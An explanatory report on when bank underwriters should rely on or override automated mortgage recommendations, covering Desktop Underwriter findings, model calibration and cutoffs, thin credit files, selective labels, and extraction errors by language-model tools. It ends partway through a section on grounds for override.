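# Human oversight of AI mortgage-lending recommendations: when a bank employee should trust the system and when not

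## How mortgage recommendations are made and who decides

A mortgage lender has to judge whether an applicant will repay the loan, and whether the house would cover the debt if they did not. In the United States, software has made the first assessment since the mid-1990s. An automated underwriting system (AUS) evaluates the application using a statistical model of risk and a set of eligibility rules, then recommends either approving the loan or sending it to a person. An employee of the lender then follows the recommendation or departs from it, and the industry calls a departure an override. Human oversight in this setting means that the employee checks the recommendation and has the authority to decide otherwise.

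Most American mortgage lending follows the requirements of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and FHA insures loans that private lenders make. Fannie Mae supplies a tool called Desktop Underwriter (DU), Freddie Mac supplies Loan Product Advisor, and FHA supplies the TOTAL Scorecard. A DU recommendation indicates whether the loan, as described, looks like one that Fannie Mae would buy, not whether the applicant ought to have a mortgage. A bank that keeps a loan on its own books can apply other standards.

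### One application, from intake to decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a nurse wants to buy her first house for $400,000. She has $60,000 for the down payment and asks for a 30-year fixed-rate loan of $340,000. That is almost exactly the average size of the loans Fannie Mae acquired in 2025, according to its annual report to investors, the *2025 Form 10-K*. She earns $7,500 a month before tax from a hospital and another $1,000 from weekend shifts at a clinic. She pays $350 a month on a car and $250 on a student loan, and her credit score is 735.

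The loan officer deals directly with the applicant. He takes her application, explains the loan options, orders her credit report with her permission and enters the figures. He often runs the file through an automated underwriting system (AUS) the same day, when most of the figures are still only what she has told him. A processor then collects the evidence: pay stubs, tax forms, bank statements, a title search and usually an appraisal. If a document contradicts the application, the processor asks for an explanation and corrects the file. The underwriter compares the evidence with the data the AUS assessed, works through the conditions attached to the recommendation, and approves the loan, refuses it or holds it until more documents arrive. Loan officers commonly earn commission on loans that close, which is one good reason for lenders to leave the decision to the underwriter.

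Underwriters sort what they need to know under credit, capacity and collateral. Credit is the borrower's record of paying debts. Capacity is the ability to make the new payment out of income, with savings as a reserve, and lenders measure it mainly by the debt-to-income ratio (DTI). Collateral is the property, and its main measure is the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), for which a lender divides the loan by the purchase price or the appraised value, whichever is lower. For the nurse:

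- LTV = $340,000 / $400,000 = 85%.
- Housing payment at 6.5% interest = $2,149 principal and interest + $400 property tax + $130 home insurance + $121 mortgage insurance = $2,800 a month.
- DTI = ($2,800 + $350 + $250) / $8,500 = 40%.

These numbers are slightly weaker than the typical borrower's. The loans that Fannie Mae acquired in 2025 had an average LTV of 77%, DTI of 38% and credit score of 757.

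Both ratios depend on facts that someone has to establish. If the underwriter finds that the clinic work is too recent to count, income falls to $7,500 and the DTI rises to 45.3%. If an appraiser values the house at $380,000, the LTV becomes 89.5%. Neither figure alone would disqualify the application. Measured by loan balance, 26% of Fannie Mae's 2025 acquisitions had a DTI above 45%, and 23% had an LTV above 90%. Weaknesses matter more in combination, and lenders use the software to weigh them together.

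### Four kinds of tool

The risk model inside an AUS does this weighing. Schwartz and Threadgill (2024), in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, a Fannie Mae white paper, explain that no single factor settles DU's recommendation and that strong points can offset weak ones. They looked at 30-year fixed-rate purchase loans with credit scores from 720 to 760, LTVs from 75% to 90% and DTIs from 35% to 45%, ranges that include the nurse's figures. In this group, loans to first-time buyers performed as well as other loans or materially better, and loans where student debt made up a meaningful share of the borrower's debts performed better than similar loans without any. Version 12.0 of DU, which Fannie Mae introduced in January 2025, therefore counts both in the borrower's favour, whereas an underwriter might well have counted the nurse's student loan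 against her.

The lender receives a recommendation and a set of messages, some of which name the risk factors behind the recommendation. The lender does not see a probability of default, although Fannie Mae tests how well the model ranks loans and how closely its predictions match later results.

Automated valuation models, a separate technology, estimate what a house is worth from property records and the sale prices of comparable homes, and typically give a range or confidence score. Fannie Mae also runs Collateral Underwriter, which scores the risk in appraisals written by human appraisers. For some loans DU offers "value acceptance", which means the lender may proceed without an appraisal. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0* (2024) raised the maximum LTV for that offer on purchases of one-unit homes from 80% to 90%. The nurse's loan, at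 85%, is now within that limit. If DU makes the offer and the lender accepts it, her underwriter will have no appraiser's opinion to compare with the price.

Extraction tools turn documents and bank data into the numbers that the risk model uses. At Univest Bank and Trust, a bank in the mid-Atlantic states, staff use AI to piece together complicated tax returns, and the head of its mortgage business told WTOP's *No Broker, No Bank, No Problem* (2026) that "a human is making the decision". DU has a validation service that compares the income on the application with payroll reports, bank deposits or tax transcripts, and reports whether the records support it. Until June 2026, the service combined each type of income across a borrower's employers and tested the total. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.1 June Update* (2026) describes the change to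 testing one employer at a time, so the hospital's pay and the clinic's pay now get separate results. If the clinic pays through a payroll company with a different name, the service may find the deposits but be unable to match them to the nurse. Its message then includes the description from the bank transfer, and the lender's staff have to work out whose money it is.

Language-model assistants are the newest of these tools and the hardest to define. Some summarise a loan file or answer questions about it, while others propose a decision. According to WTOP, Rocket Mortgage, a large online lender, says its conversational platform runs on several language models. Better, another online lender, claims that its AI system reaches decisions in a median of two minutes and 24 seconds, but this figure measures only speed.

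These assistants also create a record-keeping problem. Chang (2026), in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, an opinion piece for the trade outlet HousingWire, warns that AI decision tools can give different outputs on different runs, which limits the audit trail. An underwriter who relies on a generated summary may be unable to reproduce it a year later, when an auditor asks what she saw. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) covers the tools that lenders and servicers doing business with the company use to make and service loans. It was issued in April and took effect 120 days later, in August.

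### What the findings mean

A DU recommendation has two parts. "Approve" or "Refer" concerns risk, while "Eligible" or "Ineligible" concerns Fannie Mae's rules on what it will buy. Freddie Mac's system likewise gives a risk class and a separate eligibility result. FHA's TOTAL is only a scorecard, which lenders use through an AUS such as DU or Loan Product Advisor.

| Tool | Finding | Meaning | What it leaves to the lender |
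|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop Underwriter | Approve/Eligible | Acceptable risk, and the loan fits Fannie Mae's rules | Verify the data, meet the conditions, decide |
| Desktop Underwriter | Approve/Ineligible | Acceptable risk, but the loan fails an eligibility rule | Correct an error, change the loan or look for another programme |
| Desktop Underwriter | Refer with Caution | Too much risk for an automated approval | Check the data, change the terms or consider manual underwriting |
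| Desktop Underwriter | Out of Scope | DU cannot assess this kind of loan | Find another route, such as manual underwriting |
| Loan Product Advisor | Accept | Acceptable risk to Freddie Mac | Verify the data and check the eligibility result |
| Loan Product Advisor | Caution | Too much risk for an automated approval | Change the terms, or underwrite manually where Freddie Mac allows it |
| TOTAL Scorecard | Accept | Acceptable risk to FHA, with lighter documentation | Verify the data and have an underwriter review the appraisal |
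| TOTAL Scorecard | Refer | The score does not support an automated approval | Have an underwriter assess the whole file manually |

An employee who treats the label as a measure of an applicant's risk will sometimes misread it. According to Schwartz and Threadgill, several high risks without enough to offset them can produce either Approve/Ineligible or Refer with Caution. Fannie Mae has also changed which label some cases receive. Before version 12.0, an applicant whose bankruptcy was too recent received Refer with Caution. Since January 2025, the same applicant has received an Ineligible finding, although Fannie Mae did not change the waiting period.

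An approval holds only if the data are true. DU can compare some entries with outside records, but much of what it assesses is what the lender typed in. Fannie Mae states that it does not independently verify all the information it receives and relies on lenders' representations and warranties, the contractual promises that leave the lender answerable for the loan. In the nurse's file, being a first-time buyer counts in her favour, so a false declaration would improve the finding. Since June 2026 DU has issued a message when the application or credit report links a self-declared first-time buyer to an earlier mortgage or another home. Fannie Mae then requires the lender to confirm the declaration and, if it was wrong, to correct the file and submit it again. If the nurse's file triggered this message, a person would have to find out whether she had really owned a house or the credit bureau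 had mixed her up with a relative.

An Approve/Eligible recommendation does not oblige a lender to make the loan. Many lenders add stricter rules, known as overlays, and a mortgage insurer may set its own conditions. FHA also lists circumstances in which the lender must set aside an Accept recommendation and underwrite the loan manually.

A lender can still approve a loan after DU refers it, and any refusal is the lender's own decision. Suppose the nurse's clinic income is excluded, the appraisal comes in low and DU returns Refer with Caution. The underwriter can look for a data error, or the loan officer can suggest a smaller loan. DU also issues guidance that the lender can use with the applicant, for example that different loan terms or a 12-month bank report showing her rent payments might improve the result. Fannie Mae also buys manually underwritten loans that meet its stated requirements.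 FHA policy explicitly bars a lender from turning an applicant away solely because of the TOTAL risk assessment.

### What changed in Desktop Underwriter in 2025 and 2026

For years DU required a credit score of at least 620. It used the representative score for a single borrower and the average of the median scores for two or more borrowers, so a couple with medians of 600 and 660 qualified under this rule with an average of 630. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025) confirms that the 620 minimum no longer applies to loan files created on or after November 16, 2025. For those files, DU instead applies a minimum credit risk standard based on its own analysis of the credit report.

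Dropping the 620 minimum changed little because DU's risk model already did not use credit scores, according to Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*. The minimum only determined which borrowers the model could assess. Fannie Mae expected the change to have a negligible effect on the number of Approve/Eligible findings. Freddie Mac had already dropped its own minimum, according to MPA's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. Lenders must still order scores for every borrower before they can sell the loan, and Fannie Mae still uses scores in pricing.

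Other parties kept their own minimum credit scores. The mortgage insurer Essent (2025) lowered its minimum from 620 to 600 for loans with a DU Approve/Eligible or a Loan Product Advisor Accept/Eligible finding. Fannie Mae generally requires such insurance before it will buy a loan above 80% LTV. An applicant with a score of 590 and the nurse's 15% down payment could therefore be approved by DU but refused insurance by Essent.

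A second reported change is the addition of machine-learning models to DU in January 2026. WTOP reported it in May 2026, but Fannie Mae's own notices do not support this. *In Case You Missed It 2026* (2026), Fannie Mae's running list of its policy announcements from January to May, shows one DU release taking effect in January. Fannie Mae's *DU for Government Loans Integration Impact Memo* (2026) describes that release as support for changes at FHA and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Version 12.1 took effect in March, though its release notes were first issued on January 28. According to the list, those notes covered matters such as accessory dwelling units, renovation loans and manufactured homes.

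The January 2026 change reported by WTOP should be treated as unconfirmed until Fannie Mae documents it. The listed notices do not completely rule it out, because the list would not include a change announced in late 2025. But Fannie Mae announced changes to the risk assessment in release notes in January 2025 and June 2026, so it would be odd for it to have left out one in between. WTOP may have meant version 12.0, which was released in January 2025.

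The June 2026 update is well documented and probably matters more to people at work. Fannie Mae changed the minimum credit risk standards for files created on or after June 27 and expected a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible findings. A borrower near the threshold could have received an approval on a file created on June 26 but not on one created the next day with identical facts. Schwartz and Threadgill had said that updates to the risk assessment might come up to four times a year, compared with one or two in the past. With more frequent updates, an underwriter's sense of what DU normally approves becomes outdated sooner.

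### How widely lenders use these tools

Nearly all the loans that Fannie Mae buys go through automated underwriting. The company acquired about 987,000 conventional single-family loans in 2025, and lenders had used its Desktop Underwriter system to evaluate what it calls the "substantial majority" of that year's acquisitions. Most of the others had gone through a different automated system, such as Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Lenders underwrote the small remainder manually, but Fannie Mae does not publish the percentage.

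Lenders use the newer data sources much less often. Schwartz and Threadgill reported that in late 2024 only about 7% of recent applications to DU included enough bank data for its cash flow assessment, which can improve a borrower's result.

The survey figures on AI in the looser sense come from buyers. The property-data firm Cotality found in 2026 that three in four buyers assume AI already plays a part in the process, while 55% would rather work with a human to secure a mortgage, up from 46% a year before, WTOP reported. These figures don't show how many lenders use AI. The evidence from lenders consists of individual accounts, which differ a good deal. Online firms advertise decisions in minutes, while Univest uses AI only to prepare tax returns for a person to judge.

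## What makes a recommendation reliable for a particular borrower

Lenders have run millions of loans through automated underwriting, and most of those loans performed well, which is a reason to trust the recommendations as a group. But a model that is right on average can still be wrong about the borrower whose file an underwriter is reviewing. How far the underwriter can rely on the recommendation depends partly on the model and partly on the file.

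### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

Accuracy, the share of recommendations that turn out right, is a poor measure for mortgages because so few borrowers default. If 145 of 4,000 borrowers default, software that approved everyone would be right 96% of the time without helping the bank identify who will default.

Ranking power is a model's ability to rank riskier borrowers above safer ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

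A model is well calibrated if the default rates it predicts match the rates observed. Of the loans it gives a 3% probability of default, about 3% will default within the stated period.

The table compares two invented models on the same 4,000 loans.

| Group of 1,000 loans | Loans that defaulted | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 5 (0.5%) | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Low risk | 10 (1%) | 1% | 0.5% |
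| Medium risk | 30 (3%) | 3% | 1.5% |
| Highest risk | 100 (10%) | 10% | 5% |

Model B's predictions are each half of Model A's, so the two models rank borrowers identically and both have an AUC of 0.77. But Model B is badly calibrated. Among borrowers for whom an employee sees a prediction of 5%, 10% default.

Real models have this fault too. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a model on consumer loans issued by the online platform Lending Club from 2007 to 2016, then tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018, of which fewer than 16% defaulted. The AUC was 0.71, but the raw probabilities missed the observed default rates by 29 percentage points on average. Tiwari had given defaults extra weight in training because they were the minority, and this weighting usually inflates predicted probabilities. A standard correction that rescales the probabilities without reordering the borrowers cut the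 average gap to 6 points. Mortgages default far less often than these loans, so the figures do not apply directly, but a 6-point gap would be very large for a mortgage lender, as the next calculation shows.

Credit scores need the same check, since a score only ranks borrowers until someone establishes the default rate that goes with it. Fannie Mae has added VantageScore 4.0, a rival to the FICO score, to the loan data it gives investors. HousingWire points out that VantageScore relates differently to actual loan performance. An underwriter who knows from experience what a FICO score of 700 usually means cannot assume that a VantageScore of 700 means the same.

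### The approval cutoff

A lender can derive its cutoff from what it gains on a good loan and loses on a bad one. Call the gain G, the loss L and the probability of default p. The lender earns G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so lending pays on average when

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which rearranges to p < G / (G + L).

Suppose a lender earns $6,000 if the borrower repays and loses $94,000 if the borrower defaults. One default then cancels the profit from almost 16 repaid loans. The cutoff is a 6% probability of default (6,000 / 100,000), at which the lender breaks even on average.

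Because Model B is poorly calibrated, it puts the riskiest group's default risk at 5% and approves the group, and the lender loses $4 million on those 1,000 loans. Model A puts the risk at 10% and refuses the group. A lender choosing by accuracy would pick Model B, which approves everyone and is right 96% of the time. Model A is right only 76% of the time because it refuses 900 people who would have repaid, but the lender earns $13.5 million with it, compared with $9.5 million with Model B.

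With these figures, the expected profit on a loan is $6,000 − $100,000 × p, where p is the probability of default. That is $5,500 at an estimated probability of 0.5% and $200 at 5.8%. The software approves both loans, but the second deserves much more of an underwriter's time. If its true probability of default is 6.3%, refusal is the better choice, and few models are precise to half a percentage point. The first loan should be refused only if its true probability is above 6%, twelve times the estimate.

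Files close to the cutoff are worth spending time on because a corrected fact, such as whether the nurse's clinic income counts, is more likely to change the answer. Mistakes on these files are not especially expensive on average. For example, approving a loan at 6.3% has an expected cost of only $300. A file at 0.5% still needs its documents verified.

The cutoff is also an estimate. In *How Costly is Noise?*, a study of the US mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson (2021) assume that a default costs 40% of the loan. On the nurse's $340,000 loan, that would be $136,000. With the same $6,000 gain, the cutoff would fall to 4.2%, and the file at 5.8% would be refused.

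DU also applies a cutoff, though Fannie Mae sets it. *Desktop Underwriter Version 10.1*, a July 2017 Fannie Mae note for investors, explains that DU assigns points to risk factors, sorts applications by their risk of delinquency and approves those within a "risk tolerance threshold". The lender does not see how far a file is from the threshold, so the underwriter has to estimate this using the file itself. A high DTI together with a small down payment and no savings left over suggests that the file is closer to the threshold than a high DTI alone would.

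### Why a good average does not settle one case

A model can be well calibrated across a group of borrowers and still misjudge the risk of subgroups within it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 3% probability of default and 30 of them default, so it is perfectly calibrated for the group. Of these, 900 have steady salaries and 18 of them default, which is 2%. The other 100 have irregular incomes and 12 of them default, which is 12%. The model overstates the risk of the first subgroup by one percentage point and understates the risk of the second by a factor of four. A lender with a 6% cutoff would approve all 1,000, including the 100 whose default rate is twice the cutoff.

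Researchers have studied this problem most closely for thin credit files, which record few accounts or a short history. Blattner and Nelson linked TransUnion credit records on 50 million anonymous consumers, from 2009 to 2017, to property deeds, lender information and marketing data. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0 at the time of a mortgage application predicted default over the next 24 months. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. If the nurse's credit report contained only her car loan and her student loan, she would be in the group that the score ranks least well.

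A past default also made the score less informative. Its AUC was 0.72 for applicants who had once been at least 90 days late on a debt and 0.82 for those with clean records. Thin and blemished files are more common among low-income and minority applicants. The score's AUC was 9% lower for low-income applicants and 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and differences in what the files contained accounted for about half of each gap.

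A better model is unlikely to solve this, because it cannot extract much more from a credit report that holds little information about someone. Blattner and Nelson built several models of their own from the records of 364,979 applicants, including machine-learning models with 219 variables. They fitted separate models for each group, then tried reweighting the data so that smaller groups counted equally, but neither made much difference.

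They also used an economic model of mortgage approval to estimate how much this matters for lending. In the model, the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants. Giving both groups equally precise scores would close about half of the gap in approval rates. These estimates are less certain than the AUC figures because they depend on assumptions about how risk and noise are distributed, and on data from refinancing loans.

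The study tested a credit score, which DU's risk model does not use, but DU does use the credit report, where Blattner and Nelson found the main weakness. Rent payments and bank data can add evidence about someone with a thin file. A thin file gives the underwriter less reason to trust the recommendation, whether it is an approval or a referral, but it does not make the applicant a bad risk.

A recommendation can also be less reliable when the borrower's income is unusual. Many past borrowers earned a hospital salary, so a model has plenty of evidence about a salaried nurse. It has much less about a musician who lives on royalties, so its estimate for him depends mostly on data from borrowers who were paid in other ways.

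The income figure can also be incomplete. Fannie Mae believed that borrowers often disclose only enough income to obtain approval, according to *An Overview of Enterprise Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2019), a report by the Federal Housing Finance Agency's Office of Inspector General. A borrower who does this has a lower debt-to-income ratio (DTI) than the file shows. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the agency regulates, both told the inspectors that DTI had historically been a less reliable risk factor than credit score or loan-to-value ratio.

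A model also goes out of date when economic conditions or borrowers change, which is known as drift. In Tiwari's data, 19.7% of the loans from 2007 to 2016 defaulted, compared with 23.1% of those from 2017 and 15.8% of those from 2018. Part of this variation may come from the sample, which leaves out loans that borrowers were still repaying. Yet the factors behind the model's predictions kept almost exactly the same order of importance from 2017 to 2018. An underwriter who sees a familiar list of reasons therefore cannot conclude that the predicted probability of default is still accurate.

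Drift is hard to detect in mortgages because loans can take years to default. Fannie Mae wrote in 2017 that it had become able to assess loans from a truly post-crisis market only in the previous couple of years. When a recession starts, an underwriter may see local employers cutting jobs well before the model's developers have any new defaults to study.

A model with none of these weaknesses can still give a bad recommendation if its inputs are wrong. According to Fannie Mae, lenders before the 2008 crisis often miscalculated incomes or failed to report second mortgages, which made DTIs look lower than they were. Loan quality has improved a great deal since then. Fannie Mae's *2018 vs. 2008* reports that under 0.5% of loans delivered in 2017 had identified defects. But this is the company's own count, and it covers loans that had already passed the lender's checks. The underwriter sees the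 file earlier, when some errors have not yet been caught.

### What lenders cannot learn from their refusals

A lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and approves 8,000, and 240 of those loans default. The lender knows that 3% of the loans it made defaulted, but not how many of the 2,000 applicants it refused would have repaid. Its records would look the same whether that number was 200 or 1,900.

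Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, which makes it hard to compare the software with the staff. An underwriter who refuses an applicant that the automated underwriting system (AUS) would accept, known as a high-side override, does not normally find out whether she was right. If she approves an applicant the AUS would not accept, a low-side override, the lender can see whether the borrower repays. But she approves only the applicants who impress her, so their repayment doesn't tell the lender how the applicants rejected by both would have done. Developers face the same gap when they train the next model on past approvals.

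Blattner and Nelson used two methods to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage. The first was to follow their other debts. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, so the researchers could see whether someone refused a mortgage later fell 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity loan. This evidence is useful but indirect, since people may keep paying their mortgage when they fall behind on a credit card.

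The second method relied on the Community Reinvestment Act, under which regulators examine whether banks serve low- and moderate-income areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas shortly before an examination. The additional loans go to people the bank would otherwise have refused, so their results show how borderline applicants who were refused would have performed. If a bank makes 10 additional loans and has three additional defaults, the default rate at the margin is 30%. The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. These estimates apply to applicants near the cutoff, not to those the bank would have refused even before an examination.

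An individual lender usually has neither credit records on people it turned away nor repayment data on applicants it would normally refuse. It would have to buy the records, and to get the repayment data it would have to approve some of those applicants and accept the losses. Occasionally, a rule change serves as a natural experiment on refusals.

### What happened when Fannie Mae lifted a restriction

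Fannie Mae made such a change in July 2017. Since December 2009, DU had treated applicants with DTIs between 45% and 50% more strictly than its risk model alone would have. Even if the model approved them, they generally needed an LTV of 80% or less and savings worth 12 months of mortgage payments. Fannie Mae explained that income and debt data from before the crisis had been too inaccurate, and the economy too weak, to rely on the model at high DTIs.

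*Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024) uses confidential figures from Fannie Mae on how DU treated these applicants. Until mid-2017, about 50% of applications in the restricted range did not get an approval, compared with about 10% of those with lower DTIs. After the change, the two rates were similar.

One of Fannie Mae's example borrowers had a 48% DTI, a 20% down payment, a credit score of 740 and enough savings to cover six months of payments. The new model rated him about as risky as an otherwise weaker borrower with a 40% DTI. The old rules made his loan ineligible because his savings did not cover 12 months. That finding reflected a general doubt about the data for high-DTI borrowers, so an underwriter would have been wrong to read it as a judgment on him.

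To estimate the effect on lending, Rahman compared counties where lenders relied heavily on DU in 2016 with counties where they used it less. Approval rates in the two groups moved in parallel before the change and diverged afterwards. He estimates that approval rates rose by 5 percentage points in a county that relied entirely on DU and by 2.3 points in a county with average use.

The rise was smaller in states with more loan officers per applicant and larger in counties where a larger share of lenders let borrowers complete an application without dealing with staff. Rahman attributes this to staff being able to gather more information or underwrite a loan manually when DU does not approve it. That is plausible, but these places may differ in other ways, and he could count loan officers only by state.

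Rahman found no statistically significant rise in the share of newly eligible loans that became 90 days delinquent within two years, and concludes that some creditworthy borrowers had previously been refused. But he calculates that the data are consistent with a rise of up to 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points. He calls this small against a normal delinquency rate of 1.3%, yet it would be an increase of 20% to 28%. The housing market was also strong, and although he found no deterioration even where unemployment had grown fastest, those were not recession conditions.

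When Fannie Mae removed the restriction, it also installed a new version of the risk model that penalised high DTIs more strongly. Another of Fannie Mae's example borrowers also had a 48% DTI, with a 10% down payment, a credit score of 660 and no savings. The old model approved the risk, but the new one returned Refer with Caution. Rahman's findings therefore concern both changes together and do not show that lenders could safely have ignored the old restriction.

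The following year was less reassuring than his delinquency figures. Loans with DTIs above 45% rose from 6% of Fannie Mae's purchases in 2016 to 26% in the second quarter of 2018, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General, partly because house prices and interest rates were rising. The share of these borrowers who also had credit scores below 680 rose from 8.5% in early 2017 to 13.8% a year later. Five of the six private mortgage insurers stopped covering loans with a DTI above 45% and a score below 700, and Fannie Mae tightened DU in March and December 2018.

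By January 2019, Fannie Mae said its loans with high debt-to-income (DTI) ratios were performing as well as it had expected or slightly better. Freddie Mac said its own high-DTI loans were performing worse than loans with lower DTIs. Both statements can be true because Fannie Mae was comparing its loans with a forecast that already allowed for higher risk. The inspectors did not test either company's data.

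The old restriction probably shut out people who would have repaid. Rahman's evidence for this is some of the best available, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the additional loans carried no extra risk. Fannie Mae itself had expected average risk to rise slightly, within its existing threshold.

### Language-model tools

Language-model tools need a separate assessment because their errors differ from those of conventional risk models. A conventional risk model returns the same result whenever it receives the same data, and its developers can compare its predictions with the outcomes of millions of loans. But that data often comes from a language model that reads the borrower's documents. If the language model reads the nurse's $1,000 a month from the clinic as $10,000, her DTI drops from 40% to 19%, and the risk model's estimate will be wrong for her even if the risk model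 itself is sound.

Recent tests on financial documents found high error rates. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well six models could extract specified facts from 35 documents and return them in a fixed format. On company reports filed with the US securities regulator, no model produced valid output for any of the seven documents. Credit agreements were the easiest type, with only 13 fields to fill, but the pass rate was still 56.3% among models that could take in the documents.

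GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced valid output for 13 of the 35 documents and was about 80% accurate on those, which were mostly the easy ones, according to the benchmark paper. This resembles the selective labels problem, because accuracy on the files a tool processed is a poor guide to its accuracy on the ones it failed on. Newer models may do better, and a pay stub is far simpler than a company's annual report. But a correctly formatted form can still contain wrong numbers, and an employee cannot detect them from the form alone.

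An older method can extract some fields more accurately than a newer one. A study at the German central bank, *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), compared two language models with an older extraction system. The older system did best on simple items such as the currency and the principal amount. The language models did better on terms that required interpretation, such as how the issuer would repay the security. The researchers scored the two approaches differently, so small differences in the results mean little. A mortgage lender might still expect an older system to do better at reading wages from a standard pay stub, and a language model to do better at interpreting a borrower's letter about a gap in employment.

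Small error rates also add up over a file. If a tool reads each field correctly 98% of the time and a file has 50 fields, the chance that every field is right is 36%, assuming the errors are independent.

Some errors are easy to catch because the figures in a financial document should add up. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) describes how software can add up the extracted columns of a government budget, compare them with the printed totals and locate the mistake. A bank statement can be checked the same way, because the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals should equal the closing balance. This check catches a misread digit but not a forged statement whose figures add up.

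To catch other errors, a person has to check the original document. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a project that extracts data from Malaysian bank statements for small-business credit scoring, records where on the page each figure came from, because bank officers have to check the results before anyone uses them. This makes checking much quicker, but it only helps if the officer compares the figures with the statement.

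A language model's answers can also vary between runs. The model typically chooses among likely next words with some randomness, so the same file can produce two different summaries. This creates the audit problem that Chang describes, and it can also affect the lending decision. If one run mentions a large unexplained deposit and another leaves it out, the underwriter's view of the file depends on which summary she read. There is little public evidence on how often this happens with mortgage files. Agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is right, since a tool can repeat the same mistake. Tiwari cites his own earlier work, in which consistent automated judgments did not necessarily match human ratings.

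Tools that look up lending policy have similar limits. Tiwari tested one on 28 questions about a nine-section policy document, and the best search method ranked the right section first for 26. A lender's guidelines are far longer, and 28 questions are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

Many tools also attach a confidence level to each answer. The test is again calibration, meaning that about 95% of the fields a tool marks as 95% certain should be correct. TRUE, a mortgage technology company, argues that model confidence and extraction accuracy are not enough on their own, according to National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* (2026). The point is reasonable, though TRUE has an interest in making it because it sells a product that keeps the model's original answer beside a separately validated one. Unless the lender or its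 supplier has compared stated confidence with actual errors on documents like the nurse's, her underwriter has no good reason to read "95%" as a 95% chance that the figure is right.

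## When an employee has good grounds to override the system

There is a serious argument that an underwriter should never override the system. The system is more accurate than she is on average, and she cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong, so an override is more likely to change a right decision than to correct a wrong one. If the system is right on 90% of files and she picks which ones to override no better than chance, nine out of ten overrides will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

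### Testing the argument for deference

The claim about average accuracy has a lot of support. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. The closest evidence from lending is *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, a randomised experiment that compared car loans underwritten by people with those underwritten by an algorithm alone. The algorithm's loans earned about 10% more profit and had a default rate about 7% lower. People did roughly as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on riskier and more complicated ones, where an underwriter is most tempted to step in.

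This experiment applies only partly to mortgages. A car loan is smaller and shorter than a mortgage and requires no house appraisal. The people in the experiment also made the whole credit decision themselves, whereas a mortgage underwriter checks a recommendation for problems. Even if the software is better at weighing 20 factors together, she can still notice that one of them is false.

Whether an employee's overrides are worthwhile also depends on how much each mistake costs, so counting right and wrong answers is not enough. Suppose an underwriter at the lender with the 6% cutoff refuses 100 loans that the system approved, and 10 of them would have defaulted. She was wrong 90 times, but at $94,000 for each default and $6,000 for each repaid loan, she saved the lender $940,000 and gave up $540,000. These figures do not include the effect on the 90 applicants who would have repaid their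 loans. If she had picked 100 files at random from a group with a 3% default rate, she would have saved $282,000 and given up $582,000. She has to be right far more often when she approves applicants whom the system would refuse, because those loans are profitable only if more than 94 in 100 are repaid.

The weak point of the argument is the claim that the employee cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Meehl himself gave the standard counterexample. A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. A neighbour who knows that the man broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, however good its record.

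The example works because the fact is certain, the formula did not include it, and its effect is large and obvious. Most doubts about a loan file lack at least one of these features. Meehl thought such cases were rare and warned that experts who went looking for them would find too many. In a mortgage office, the equivalent of the broken leg might be a letter announcing that the nurse's hospital will close in March. The underwriter can act on it without being a better judge of credit than DU, because she knows that DU assessed a salary that is about to stop.

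Without a specific fact to go on, people are not especially good at finding the system's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of debt-collection cases, found that reviewers who saw a wrong AI recommendation tended to do slightly worse on those cases than reviewers who had no AI help. An employee who has no specific reason to override the system should therefore follow its recommendation, even if the employee is an experienced underwriter who feels uneasy about the file.

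### Five grounds for departing from a recommendation

A wrong input is the easiest ground to act on. If an extraction tool entered the nurse's clinic pay as $10,000 a month, the underwriter should correct the figure and run the file again rather than estimate how much weaker the file really is. The model can then weigh the true income along with everything else. For FHA-insured loans, a lender may rely on an approval only if it has checked the inputs. HUD's *Final Underwriting Decision (TOTAL)* (2015), a section of the handbook issued by FHA's parent department, requires the lender to verify that all the information entered is "true, complete, and accurate".

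A second run is not enough when DU approves a loan after leaving out a debt that the borrower disputes, because the lender then has to find out who is right. Under Fannie Mae's rules, the lender may keep the automated result if the debt belongs to someone else or the borrower can disprove the adverse information, for example with cancelled checks. If the debt is the borrower's and the record is accurate and complete, the lender can no longer sell the loan based on DU's approval. It may still underwrite the loan manually if Fannie Mae allows that for the type of loan.

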